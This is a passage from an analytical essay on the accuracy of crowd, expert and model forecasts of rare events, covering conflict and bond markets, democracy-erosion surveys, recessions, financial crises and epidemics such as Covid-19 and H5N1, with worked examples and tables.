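*Pricing Conflict Risk* (Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera, 2023) raises this objection to Chadefaux and studies 313 outbreaks of conflict in 44 countries from 2004 to 2020. Two weeks after the start of conflicts that involved the state, bond prices had fallen by about 1.2 points out of 100. The researchers' model of bondholders' expected losses implies that prices reflected only 14% of the loss at first and about 75% after 15 days. Investors were slow to react even after the fighting was public, and seem to have slightly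 underestimated its costs. Before the outbreaks, the affected countries' bond prices had not moved differently from other countries', so investors did not foresee the dates. Prices fell most in countries with no conflict in the previous ten years, where a low forecast of conflict was reasonable. The sample omits the poorest and most fragile states, which sell few bonds abroad.

Other studies suggest that investors do notice danger in advance. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (Waldenström and Frey, 2007) found sudden changes in bond yields which suggest that more people in the Nordic countries saw a rising threat of war between 1938 and early 1940 than historians used to say. *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 300,000 monthly bond prices since 1822 and found that military threats lowered prices for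 the threatened countries but not for the countries making the threats.

Chadefaux also raises the possibility that a correct forecast can prevent a war. Suppose 20 crises are heading for war, observers spot ten of them, and diplomats defuse five of those ten. Fifteen wars follow, and ten of them are surprises. Observers would then have missed two thirds of the wars, although they had spotted half of the crises. Forecasts of coups may have the same problem, since a president who learns of a plot can arrest the plotters.

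### An expert panel that expected too much trouble

Experts on one American panel overestimated the risk of harmful political events, although critics of crowd forecasts expect experts to underestimate it. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor democracy in the United States, regularly surveys several hundred colleagues about events such as election violence or the prosecution of opponents. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers all 69 clearly bad events with known outcomes from four surveys before October 2024. Each event had 254 forecasts on average. The experts gave the events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% of them happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average probability was 44%, and 11% of the events happened.

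Pooling the forecasts did not remove the bias. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, only one happened, the indictment of Hunter Biden by the end of 2023. Of the 16 events with a median above 75%, 13 happened. About 15 of all 69 events happened (22%), so only about one of the 13 with medians from 50% to 75% can have happened. Individual forecasts below 10% were better calibrated. They averaged 5%, and the events happened 3% of the time.

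To correct the bias, Little fitted a smooth curve, similar to the recalibration formula but more flexible, to the median forecasts and the outcomes. The curve lowers a median of 70% to 41% and one of 50% to 14%, and leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged. The average squared error was 0.20 for individual forecasts, 0.17 for the median and 0.10 for the corrected median. Always forecasting 22%, the base rate for such events, would also have scored 0.17, though nobody could have known that rate exactly beforehand.

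The improvement is probably overstated, because Little seems to have fitted the curve to the same 69 events used to score it. Little also notes that the events are linked, since all of them concern one country and many depend on one politician. Experts who rated American democracy lowest overpredicted most, while specialists in American politics overpredicted least, though still by almost 20 percentage points. This suggests that the experts' general pessimism raised their probabilities somewhat. But if democratic norms eroded faster after 2024, a correction fitted to earlier years would make the forecasts too low, much as Goldstone's model failed in later decades.

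Bright Line Watch still uses the correction. In July 2026 its corrected expert forecast gave a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede that autumn (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). The Metaculus crowd gave 17%, and three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%.

The same report describes two events that had already happened when the Metaculus crowd gave them low odds. Forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026, but Nancy Lacore, a recently retired vice admiral, had filed on 20 January to run for Congress. They also gave a 13% chance that a large government contract would go to a firm that had donated to a group linked to the president, although the Department of Homeland Security had already awarded one.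 Two AI systems pointed out the first case and one of them the second, and Metaculus then marked both questions as yes. The forecasts were too low because few people had checked the news against the wording of the question, and anyone relying on a forecast for an obscure question should do that first.

By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch tracked for 2025 and 2026 had happened. Four of them came before the forecasting began in December 2025. The five events with the highest forecasts all happened, and so did the two that the crowd had put at 7% and 13%. We can't yet say whether the forecasts as a whole were too low, because the other 26 events have until the end of the year to happen.

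## Recessions and financial crises

Perhaps the best-known evidence that consensus forecasts miss sudden change comes from recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened 153 times, or in about 12% of country-years. In April of the year before, the average private forecast was for negative growth in only 5 of those cases.

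### Forecast recessions that never came

That figure starts from the recessions, so it is a hindsight check, and even perfect forecasts can look bad in one. But An and colleagues also report how often economists forecast a recession that didn't come, which lets us sort all 1,306 country-years by forecast instead:

| Date of the forecast | Forecasts below zero | Recession followed | Forecasts above zero | Recession followed |
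|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 13 | 5 (38%) | 1,293 | 148 (11%) |
| October of the year before | 32 | 14 (44%) | 1,274 | 139 (11%) |
| April of the year itself | 111 | 84 (76%) | 1,195 | 69 (6%) |
| October of the year itself | 151 | 118 (78%) | 1,155 | 35 (3%) |

When economists forecast growth in April of the year before the one being forecast, a recession followed in 11.4% of cases, almost the same as the 11.7% rate across all country-years. Most of their few recession forecasts at that point were wrong. By October of the forecast year itself, they forecast 151 recessions and 153 happened, so they were no longer predicting too few. But more than a fifth of the recessions they forecast didn't happen, and they missed more than a fifth of those that did.

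Forty of the 153 recessions fell in 2009, so they are not 153 separate tests. Economists did better from 2008 onwards, forecasting 59 of 83 recessions by April of the recession year, compared with 25 of 70 before 2008. This may be weak evidence of greater skill, because the worldwide collapse of late 2008 was hard to miss by April 2009.

Official forecasters did no better. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 6 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before and 113 by October of the recession year. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private consensus, so pooling the two would add very little. According to a separate count in BNN Bloomberg (2019), the IMF had projected 111 slumps by the spring of the year in question, fewer than a quarter of those that happened. The share at that point is about half in An and colleagues' data. The BNN Bloomberg count includes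 very small economies such as Nauru, which probably explains some of the gap.

An and colleagues also looked at booms, which they defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Economists missed those too, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Their forecasts stay too close to normal in both directions, so optimism alone doesn't seem to explain the errors.

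### Why the consensus never looks like a crisis year

Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% in a normal year and −2% in a recession. If the aim is to keep the squared error small, the best single forecast is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

forecast = 2.5 − 4.5 × (chance of a recession)

A 12% chance of recession gives a growth forecast of 2.0%, a 30% chance gives 1.2%, and a 50% chance gives 0.3%. The forecast falls below zero only when the chance passes 56%, and it reaches −2% only when the economist is certain of a recession. Likewise, if growth in a financial crisis year would be −5%, a forecaster who gave a crisis a 25% chance would still publish a growth forecast of 0.6%.

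The consensus forecast predicts a crisis-sized fall in output only if nearly all forecasters are nearly certain of a crisis at the same time, which tends to happen only once the crisis is under way. In December 2008, three months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the average forecast for US growth in 2009 was −1.1%, and the outcome was −2.6% (Gascon, 2023, *Professional Forecasters' Outlook for 2023 and Caveats Based on Past Performance*).

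An and colleagues' count therefore mostly tests whether economists thought a recession was more likely than not. They seldom thought so a year ahead, perhaps rightly, given how little anyone could know that early.

The spread between economists' forecasts doesn't show what probabilities they had in mind. Gascon used the Blue Chip survey of about fifty US forecasters to calculate a range from the average of the ten lowest growth forecasts to the average of the ten highest. From 1993 to 2022, the outcome fell within that range in only 46.7% of years. The range measures how far the economists' central guesses differ, so this result doesn't establish that they were severely overconfident. Fifty people who all forecast 2% might each think that 0% is quite possible. Over the same years, the consensus was too high by only 0.1 points on average, so it had no general bias towards optimism.

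### The recession of 2023

In 2022 the US central bank was raising interest rates to bring down inflation, which had reached 8.6%, and economists forecast a recession. In June, more than two thirds of 49 US macroeconomists expected one in 2023 (Bove, 2022, *Over two thirds of economists believe a recession is likely to hit*). In October, economists in a Wall Street Journal survey put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 63% on average, up from 49% in July (NAM, *Recession May Loom, Economists Say*). They expected output to shrink slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023. A Bloomberg survey of 42 economists put the chance at 60%, and a statistical model built by two Bloomberg economists put it at 100% (The Edge Singapore).

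No recession came. Output grew at annual rates of 2% and 2.4% in the first two quarters of 2023. Economists had expected 1.5% for the second (Fortune, 2023). Growth reached 4.9% in the third quarter, according to the economics blog Econbrowser. Consensus odds of a recession still stayed at 65% for most of the year (BCG Henderson Institute, 2023).

An economist writing on Econlib concluded that the profession had a record of "100% failure" because it had missed every recent American recession and predicted one that didn't occur. That is too harsh on the 2023 forecast. An event with a 63% chance fails to happen 37% of the time, and the various surveys count as one miss because they questioned members of the same profession who were looking at the same inflation figures. Bad luck can't explain the miss by Bloomberg's model, though, because it put the chance of a recession at 100%.

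The miss does count against the idea that economists avoid forecasting recessions for fear of embarrassment, because in 2022 a majority of them forecast one well in advance. An and colleagues list this fear among the possible reasons for their results, since a false alarm may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a correct warning helps it.

We can compare point forecasts with probabilities in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), for which a regional branch of the central bank questioned 38 forecasters:

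| Quarter of 2023 | Median growth forecast (annual rate) | Average chance that output falls |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 47.2% |
| Second | 0.2% | 49.4% |
| Third | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| Fourth | 2.1% | 43.5% |

The growth forecasts alone showed a weak year with no recession, yet the same forecasters put the chance of a fall in output at almost one half in every quarter. That probability looks odd for the fourth quarter, when forecast growth was 2.1%. If quarterly growth typically misses its forecast by 2 or 3 points, a forecast of 2.1% implies roughly a one in five chance that output falls. Some panel members may have expected a late recession while others expected a recovery by then, and the median would not reflect the first group's view.

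The probabilities add up to 1.4 expected falls in output over the first three quarters, but there were none. If the quarters were independent, the chance of seeing none would be 14%. The real chance was higher because a recession usually lasts for several quarters, so the result is disappointing but compatible with good calibration.

The survey's longer record is weak evidence that forecasters are too pessimistic. The Philadelphia Fed asks them for the probability that output will fall in a given quarter, which is not quite the probability of a recession, and calls the figure for the next quarter the anxious index. Liow calculated in *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index* that the index had averaged 19% since the survey began in the late 1960s, while output fell in 14% of quarters. Over 55 years, that would be about 42 expected falls and 31 actual ones. Because falls come in clusters,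 luck could explain much of the difference.

Other assessments of the same survey are mixed. In *Can Economists Predict Recessions?*, Majerovitz (2023) calls the quarter-ahead forecasts fairly accurate but very uncertain. *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts*, which estimated a smooth curve relating stated to actual probabilities, found strong evidence of miscalibration in professional forecasts of recessions. None of this supports the view that economists systematically underestimate the chance of a downturn. The evidence for that view comes almost entirely from their point forecasts.

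### Growth-at-risk

The Philadelphia Fed also asks for density forecasts, in which each forecaster gives the chance that annual growth will fall in each of 11 ranges. The staff average these probabilities, which preserves the probability a pessimist gives to very low growth better than averaging quantiles would.

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, estimated such distributions from data instead of asking people. They used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of the outcomes. For the 5th percentile, the method penalises an outcome below the line 19 times as heavily as one equally far above it, so about 5% of outcomes end up below the line. Their predictors were current US growth and an index of financial conditions, which combines 105 measures from the money, debt and stock markets and the banking system. They then fitted a smooth, possibly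 lopsided curve to four of the percentiles, which gave a probability for any level of growth.

When financial conditions tightened, the low percentiles of future growth dropped a long way, but the high percentiles barely moved. Adrian and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with a simpler model in which tight conditions lower average growth and also make it more variable. Some invented numbers show how that works, assuming a bell curve:

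| | Normal conditions | Tight conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 95th percentile | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| 5th percentile | 0.5% | −2.4% |
| Chance that output falls | 2.3% | 27% |

The average forecast drops by only 1.5 points and stays positive, while the chance of a fall in output increases about twelvefold. Economists call the 5th percentile of predicted growth "growth-at-risk".

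To check the method, Adrian and colleagues repeated the estimation for every quarter from 1993, using only data from earlier quarters. The results were almost the same as with the full data, even though the early estimates used no data from the 2008 crisis. The low percentiles were also well calibrated. However, the test used the final, revised growth figures and index values, which nobody had at the time.

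In a paper that Brookings summarised, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and three other economists found that financial variables help to describe the current state of the economy but have "very limited predictive power" for the risks to growth. If they are right, a growth-at-risk estimate can help people notice a downturn that is starting but gives little warning of one next year.

### Slow consensus, jumpy individuals

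In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published a simple test for slow updating. It relates the error in a consensus forecast to the latest revision of that forecast:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast)

If forecasters immediately used all available information, the latest revision would not help predict the error, and b would be zero. A positive b means the consensus moved in the right direction but not far enough.

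If news should cut a growth forecast from 2% to 1% but only half the panel revises this quarter, the consensus falls to 1.5%, a revision of −0.5 points. Growth then turns out to be 1% on average, an error of −0.5 points, so b, the ratio of the average error to the revision, is 1. If three quarters of the panel had revised, the consensus would have fallen to 1.25% and b would be one third. Anyone who knows b can correct the consensus by adding b times the latest revision. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that b was clearly positive for professional forecasts of US inflation.

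In a related test, An and colleagues checked whether one revision to a growth forecast predicts the next. If the consensus fell by 1 point between October and April, it fell by roughly another 0.3 points by the following October. The effect was stronger for emerging economies than for advanced ones, and stronger for private forecasters than for the IMF. They found no reliable link in recession years, when forecasters cut their forecasts fast but still by too little. A forecaster can't use this difference between recession years and other years, because nobody knows in April which years will end as recessions.

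Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression to individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). For most of the quantities they studied, individuals revised their forecasts too far (b was negative), even where b was positive for the consensus.

Both can be true if forecasters have different information. Suppose growth is normally 2% but is heading for 0% this year. Four economists each have a different noisy reading of the economy. The readings are so unreliable that each economist should move their forecast only halfway from 2% to their reading, but all of them move it three quarters of the way.

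| Economist | Reading | Justified forecast | Actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3% | −0.5% | −1.75% |
| B | −1% | 0.5% | −0.25% |
| C | 1% | 1.5% | 1.25% |
| D | 3% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Average | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Each economist has overreacted. When one of them cuts a forecast by 1.5 points, growth turns out 0.5 points higher than the new forecast on average over many years, so b is −⅓ for individuals. Yet the consensus has underreacted. It fell from 2% to 0.5% when it should have reached 0%, so b is +⅓ for the consensus. The errors in the four readings cancel when averaged, so the average reading deserves full weight, but nobody gave it that much. The three coup analysts, who each saw a different sign, produced too low a forecast for the same reason.

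The explanation holds only if economists neglect one another's forecasts, which is a little puzzling because the consensus is public. They may not trust it, or they may be paid to have their own views. Whatever the reason, someone using a consensus forecast should move it somewhat further in the direction of its last revision, while someone using one economist's forecast should usually undo part of the last revision.

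Such a correction improves forecasts only on average. In late 2022 the Philadelphia Fed's panel cut its growth forecast for 2023 from 1.3% to 0.7%. Correcting for the pattern in An and colleagues' data would have lowered it further, to about 0.5%, but growth was at least 2% in each of the next three quarters.

### Credit booms before financial crises

Financial crises have a reputation for being even less predictable than recessions. Timothy Geithner, the US treasury secretary after the 2008 crisis, wrote that they "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues tested this in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They used a list of crises that includes bank panics and episodes in which bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed. By this definition, a crisis began in about 4% of country-years.

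A country was in the "red zone" if, over the previous three years, its debt relative to the size of its economy had grown faster than in 80% of all country-years and its asset prices had grown faster than in two thirds of them. Separate red zones were defined for businesses, using business debt and share prices, and for households, using household debt and house prices.

| Situation | Crisis within one year | Crisis within three years |
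|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 14% | 37% |
| Neither debt nor prices growing fast | – | about 7% |

Of the crises, 64% came within three years of a red-zone year. The combination raised the probability of a crisis more than either part did alone. A large rise in debt alone raised it much less, which helps explain why earlier studies that looked only at credit found crises hard to predict.

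The red zone also gives many false alarms. More than half of the business red-zone years and almost two thirds of the household ones had no crisis in the following three years. Nor does the red zone show exactly when a crisis will start. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007, so a forecaster who predicted a crisis within twelve months in each of those years would have been wrong the first four times.

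Because it is easy to find a pattern that fits known history, Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds calculated only from data available up to each year. The business red zone then raised the three-year probability of a crisis by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and the household red zone by 24 instead of 30. Ending the analysis in 2000, before the crisis that made the theory popular, left the business result almost unchanged and strengthened the household one. The household signal failed in developing countries, where the researchers had little data. Red-zone years also come in runs and affect many countries at once, so there are far fewer independent cases than country-years.

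With a measure of how many other countries were overheating included, the estimated chance of a US crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. Spread evenly, 51% over three years is about 21% a year. If growth would be 3% without a crisis and −3% with one, a forecaster who accepted that estimate would have forecast growth of about 1.7%. In January 2008, the consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3%, according to An and colleagues, and actual growth was about −3%.

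It is therefore fair to criticize the consensus for being over a point too high, but not for being 6 points too high. Even the smaller figure assumes the risk of a crisis was no greater in early 2008 than in 2006, though the crisis had begun by then. The 3% forecast made almost no allowance for a crisis.

Overly optimistic growth forecasts may also help cause the downturns they fail to predict. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) found that recessions and fiscal problems were more likely in countries for which the IMF's earlier growth forecasts had been too optimistic. One plausible explanation is that governments and companies borrow in expectation of growth that doesn't happen. This fits the red-zone evidence, and it means a high growth forecast during a credit boom deserves less trust than the same forecast in an ordinary year.

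A bank supervisor can act on a red-zone warning without knowing when a crisis would come. Greenwood and colleagues calculated that never acting on such warnings is a government's best policy only if false alarms are extremely harmful compared with missed crises, perhaps implausibly so.

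## Epidemics

Forecasting an epidemic involves two separate tasks, estimating the probability that a disease will spread worldwide and forecasting how fast cases will rise once it is spreading. Most of the well-known Covid-19 forecasts date from late January 2020 or later, when the virus was already spreading in China, so they provide little evidence about whether crowds can foresee a pandemic.

Pandemics are too rare for anyone to properly score yearly forecasts of them. One forecaster quoted in *Bird Flu* assumed that an influenza pandemic happens about every 25 years, which is a 4% chance each year. At that rate, as with one country's coup risk, it would take centuries to show that a yearly forecast of 2% was too low. The next best evidence comes from the early weeks of Covid-19 and the later scares about other diseases.

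### The first weeks of Covid-19

By 27 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 cases of the new coronavirus, and the crowd on Metaculus already expected many more. On Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), which closed on 10 February, 73 forecasters gave a 78.9% chance that more than 100,000 people would catch the virus before 2021. More than 100,000 was the highest answer the question allowed. A forum thread from late January, *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, mentions another Metaculus forecast, a 7% chance of more than a billion cases that year, or about one person in eight.

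Short-range forecasts also did well at first. For Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported* (2020), open from 27 January to 3 February, the median forecast was 17,970 and the outcome was about 17,500. For Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020), which closed on 1 March, the median forecast was 7,847. The outcome was 9,171, which fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution.

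Superforecasters did badly on a similar question. On 20 February, a group of them gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March, and two weeks later they saw no reason to change their estimate, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. By 13 March they had raised it only to 13%, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The count had passed 200,000 by 19 March.

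The 3% forecast is weak evidence because people remember it for having failed. The 13% forecast is harder to excuse. The WHO had reported 125,288 cases by 12 March, with about 7,000 new ones that day and 5,000 the day before. Eurasia Group calculated that the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March "at this rate", meaning with roughly the same number of new cases every day. If new cases had grown by only 7% a day, the total would have been about 202,000. Daily cases had just risen by 40%, so the crowd gave a low probability to an outcome that required only modest further growth.

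On Good Judgment Open, 831 people forecast the answer to *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). The final crowd forecast gave 100% to the right answer, but the count had already passed 200,000 when the question closed. The 100% is therefore not evidence of foresight, and checking a crowd's record requires forecasts with dates.

Infectious disease experts missed the March surge too. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of US disease modellers and averages their probabilities. On 16 and 17 March 2020, 18 modellers forecast the number of reported US cases. Their pooled 80% range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and the outcome was 33,404. For 29 March the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the outcome was 139,061, which exceeded the highest estimates of 15 of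 the 18 modellers. (A commenter on the forum post *A quick and crude comparison* mentions unconfirmed claims that a news report misdated the experts' forecasts.) Testing probably explains part of the error, since a country that tests more people reports more cases. The same modellers' 80% range for US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 reached 1.2 million and included the outcome, 379,705.

### How often the outcome fell inside people's ranges

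Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and a virologist. Each person gave a best guess for four quantities at the end of the year, and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

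| Quantity | Outcome | Median expert guess | Median public guess | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

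If everyone had been well calibrated, about 75% of the ranges should have contained the outcome. Experts and the public both expected too few deaths and infections, but they overestimated how deadly the virus was worldwide, the public by a factor of ten.

The percentages are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because everyone was forecasting the same epidemic. Asking for a best guess first also tends to make people's ranges narrower. But Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies, mostly of professionals making judgements in their own fields, and in every study the 90% ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

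### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

From April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst collected forecasts from dozens of modelling teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Most came from statistical or epidemic models rather than people's judgement, but the organisers combined them as they would the forecasts of a panel of people.

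Each team forecast deaths for each state and week as a set of 23 percentiles. The organisers averaged the teams' values at each percentile until late July 2020, when they switched to the median. They compared the result with a no-change forecast, which kept weekly deaths over the next month at last week's level, with a range based on the size of past changes.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over 79 weeks with a rule that penalises both wide ranges and misses. For a 50% range, the penalty is the width plus four times the distance from the range to any outcome outside it. If the range is 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30, the penalty is 20 + 40 = 60.

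| Death forecasts, one to four weeks ahead | Error relative to no change | Outcomes inside 95% ranges | Outcomes inside 50% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| No change | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| Worst single model | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

The pooled forecast had 39% less error than the no-change forecast. It ranked first less often than any individual model, but in the top half more than three quarters of the time. The best individual model was nearly as accurate, though nobody could have identified it in April 2020.

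Forecasts of cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. At the state level, only 7 of 22 models beat the no-change forecast. When cases were growing quickly, in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the outcome was outside the pooled 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

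Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that checking only periods of fast growth means selecting them in hindsight. For deaths, the pooled ranges contained the outcome about as often as intended over the whole period, so their worse results during surges may be mostly an expected effect of that selection. For cases, the ranges were too narrow overall. Even with the quiet weeks included, no team's 50% ranges contained the outcome more than 36% of the time at any geographic level.

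Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by a few weeks, while cases have no such reliable early signal. People may do better than models at forecasting cases. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three comparisons, covering flu and Covid-19, in which human forecasters tended to beat models on cases, although the pooled models did better on Covid-19 deaths. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only one entry's 95% ranges contained more than 80% of outcomes during the autumn 2022 surge. That entry used human judgement, but it didn't submit enough forecasts to qualify for the full-season comparison.

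### Why forecasts go wrong at turning points

Many models assume that the recent rate of growth will continue. Suppose weekly cases are 100, 100, 200, 400, 800 and then 400. One model forecasts no change, another repeats last week's growth factor, and a third uses the geometric mean of the last two weeks' growth factors. After cases rise from 100 to 200, the models forecast 200, 400 and 283 for the following week. The median forecast is 283, but cases reach 400. When cases reach 800, the models forecast 800, 1,600 and 1,600, so the median is 1,600 just before cases fall to 400.

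Cramer and colleagues found that models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Lopez and colleagues found that teams forecast an increase most often when cases were peaking. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) adjusted the Hub's pooled forecasts for the usual shape of an epidemic curve, which improved their accuracy, particularly around peaks. So forecasters could have avoided some of the error by using recent data, although the researchers made the adjustment after the fact.

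Pooling adds a different error when models forecast further ahead and differ on when cases will peak. For example, three models might all forecast that cases will double each week to a peak of 64,000 and then halve each week, but place the peak in different weeks.

| Weekly cases (thousands) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 32 | **64** | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
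| Model B | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | **64** | 32 | 16 |
| Model C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | **64** |
| Median | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Mean | 7 | 14 | 28 | 24 | 32 | 24 | 28 |

Every model forecasts a peak of 64,000, but the median and the mean never exceed 32,000. The median also has two peaks, though no model forecast two. In *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026) also got lowered and multiple peaks when they pooled simulated Covid-19 curves week by week.

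The median is a reasonable forecast for any one week, since at most one of the three models expects 64,000 in that week, but it badly underestimates how many hospital beds the worst week will require. To forecast the peak, we should pool each model's highest value, which gives 64,000. If one of the models is right, at least one week is certain to exceed 50,000, although the chance for any particular week is never above one in three.

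*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll et al., 2020) shows that summarizing simulations day by day can hide how high an epidemic will peak. In its example, epidemiologists on an imaginary island know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Their daily summary suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, but every simulated curve peaks above 4,000. In a set of 500 simulations for Denmark, 67% of the curves had peaks above the 75th percentile for the day they peaked. Juul and colleagues recommend ranking whole curves, or calculating the share of curves in which something harmful happens, such as 300 new patients a day for 20 days.

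The flattening caused by pooling probably explains little of why the Hub missed surges, because its forecasts looked only four weeks ahead and most of the individual models missed them too. Pooled forecasts can also overpredict. In Australia they tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, though the outcomes still fell within the forecast ranges, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. Flattening matters more for projections over several months and for anyone who reads a peak off a pooled chart.

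### Alarms that came to little

Forecasters have also overestimated epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37% of the forecasts were within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven "best case" forecasts were too high.

Bird flu has been the main scare since Covid-19. The H5N1 virus spread to cow herds in 16 US states, and California declared an emergency, according to *H5N1*. *Top virologists sound the alarm on bird flu* (Greenfield, Fortune, 2025) reports that virologists from more than 40 countries warned of the threat in April 2025. Crowd forecasters were much calmer. On Metaculus' *Will there be any reported human-to-human transmission of highly pathogenic avian influenza* (2024), 177 forecasters gave a 5% chance of this happening before 2026. A related question put the chance of 10,000 US cases by then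 at 2%. On Good Judgment Open's *Will the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a public health emergency*, 38 people gave a 7% chance of an international emergency over H5N1 before 2026. None of these events happened.

Counting the misses and the scares together gives a fairer picture than either alone:

| Event | Crowd forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 Covid-19 infections before 2021 | 79% | Yes |
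| Over 200,000 reported Covid-19 cases by 20 March 2020 | 3% | Yes |
| H5N1 spreading between people before 2026 | 5% | No |
| 10,000 US cases of H5 bird flu before 2026 | 2% | No |
| WHO emergency over H5N1 before 2026 | 7% | No |

The four low forecasts add up to 0.17 expected events, and one event occurred. If the questions were independent, at least one event would occur about 16% of the time even if every forecast probability were correct. The three bird flu questions are closely linked, and the Covid-19 question is famous because the forecast failed, so this list can't show that crowds underpredict outbreaks.

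Crowd forecasts of the same outbreak can also differ a lot. Metaculus' *Will the WHO declare H5 avian influenza* (2025), which was open for one day in October 2025 and included forecasts by bots, gave a 15% chance of an emergency before 2026. The platform's main question, with 267 forecasters, gave 1%.

Longer-range forecasts look too high, if anything. In mid-2026, fewer than 30 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 29% chance of an H5N1 pandemic before 2030 (listed alongside the question *500k H5Nx influenza cases before 2025?*). That is about 9% a year, more than twice the 4% base rate for all influenza pandemics. Hoga and Lehmann found that people overestimate events that could happen on any day before a deadline, and this forecast may be another example.

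The higher number could still be right if the danger has grown. The virologist Rasmussen argues in *How to Cause a Bird Flu Pandemic* (2026) that the risk has never been higher, but that nobody can predict whether the virus will start to spread easily between people. In the autumn of 2026, three dairy workers in Washington State caught bird flu and one died. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) reports no sign of spread between people and rates the risk to the general public as low.

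Crowds can also give very small probabilities during a scare. After a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of suspected plague, forecasters at Sentinel, a group with strong tournament records, gave a 0.7% chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0% (Alexander (2026), *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). They pointed out that there were no other known cases and that antibiotics can usually contain plague. The deadline is in autumn 2027, and even then we won't be able to tell from a single quiet year whether 0.1% or 2.0% was closer to the truth.

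## Jumps in technology outside AI

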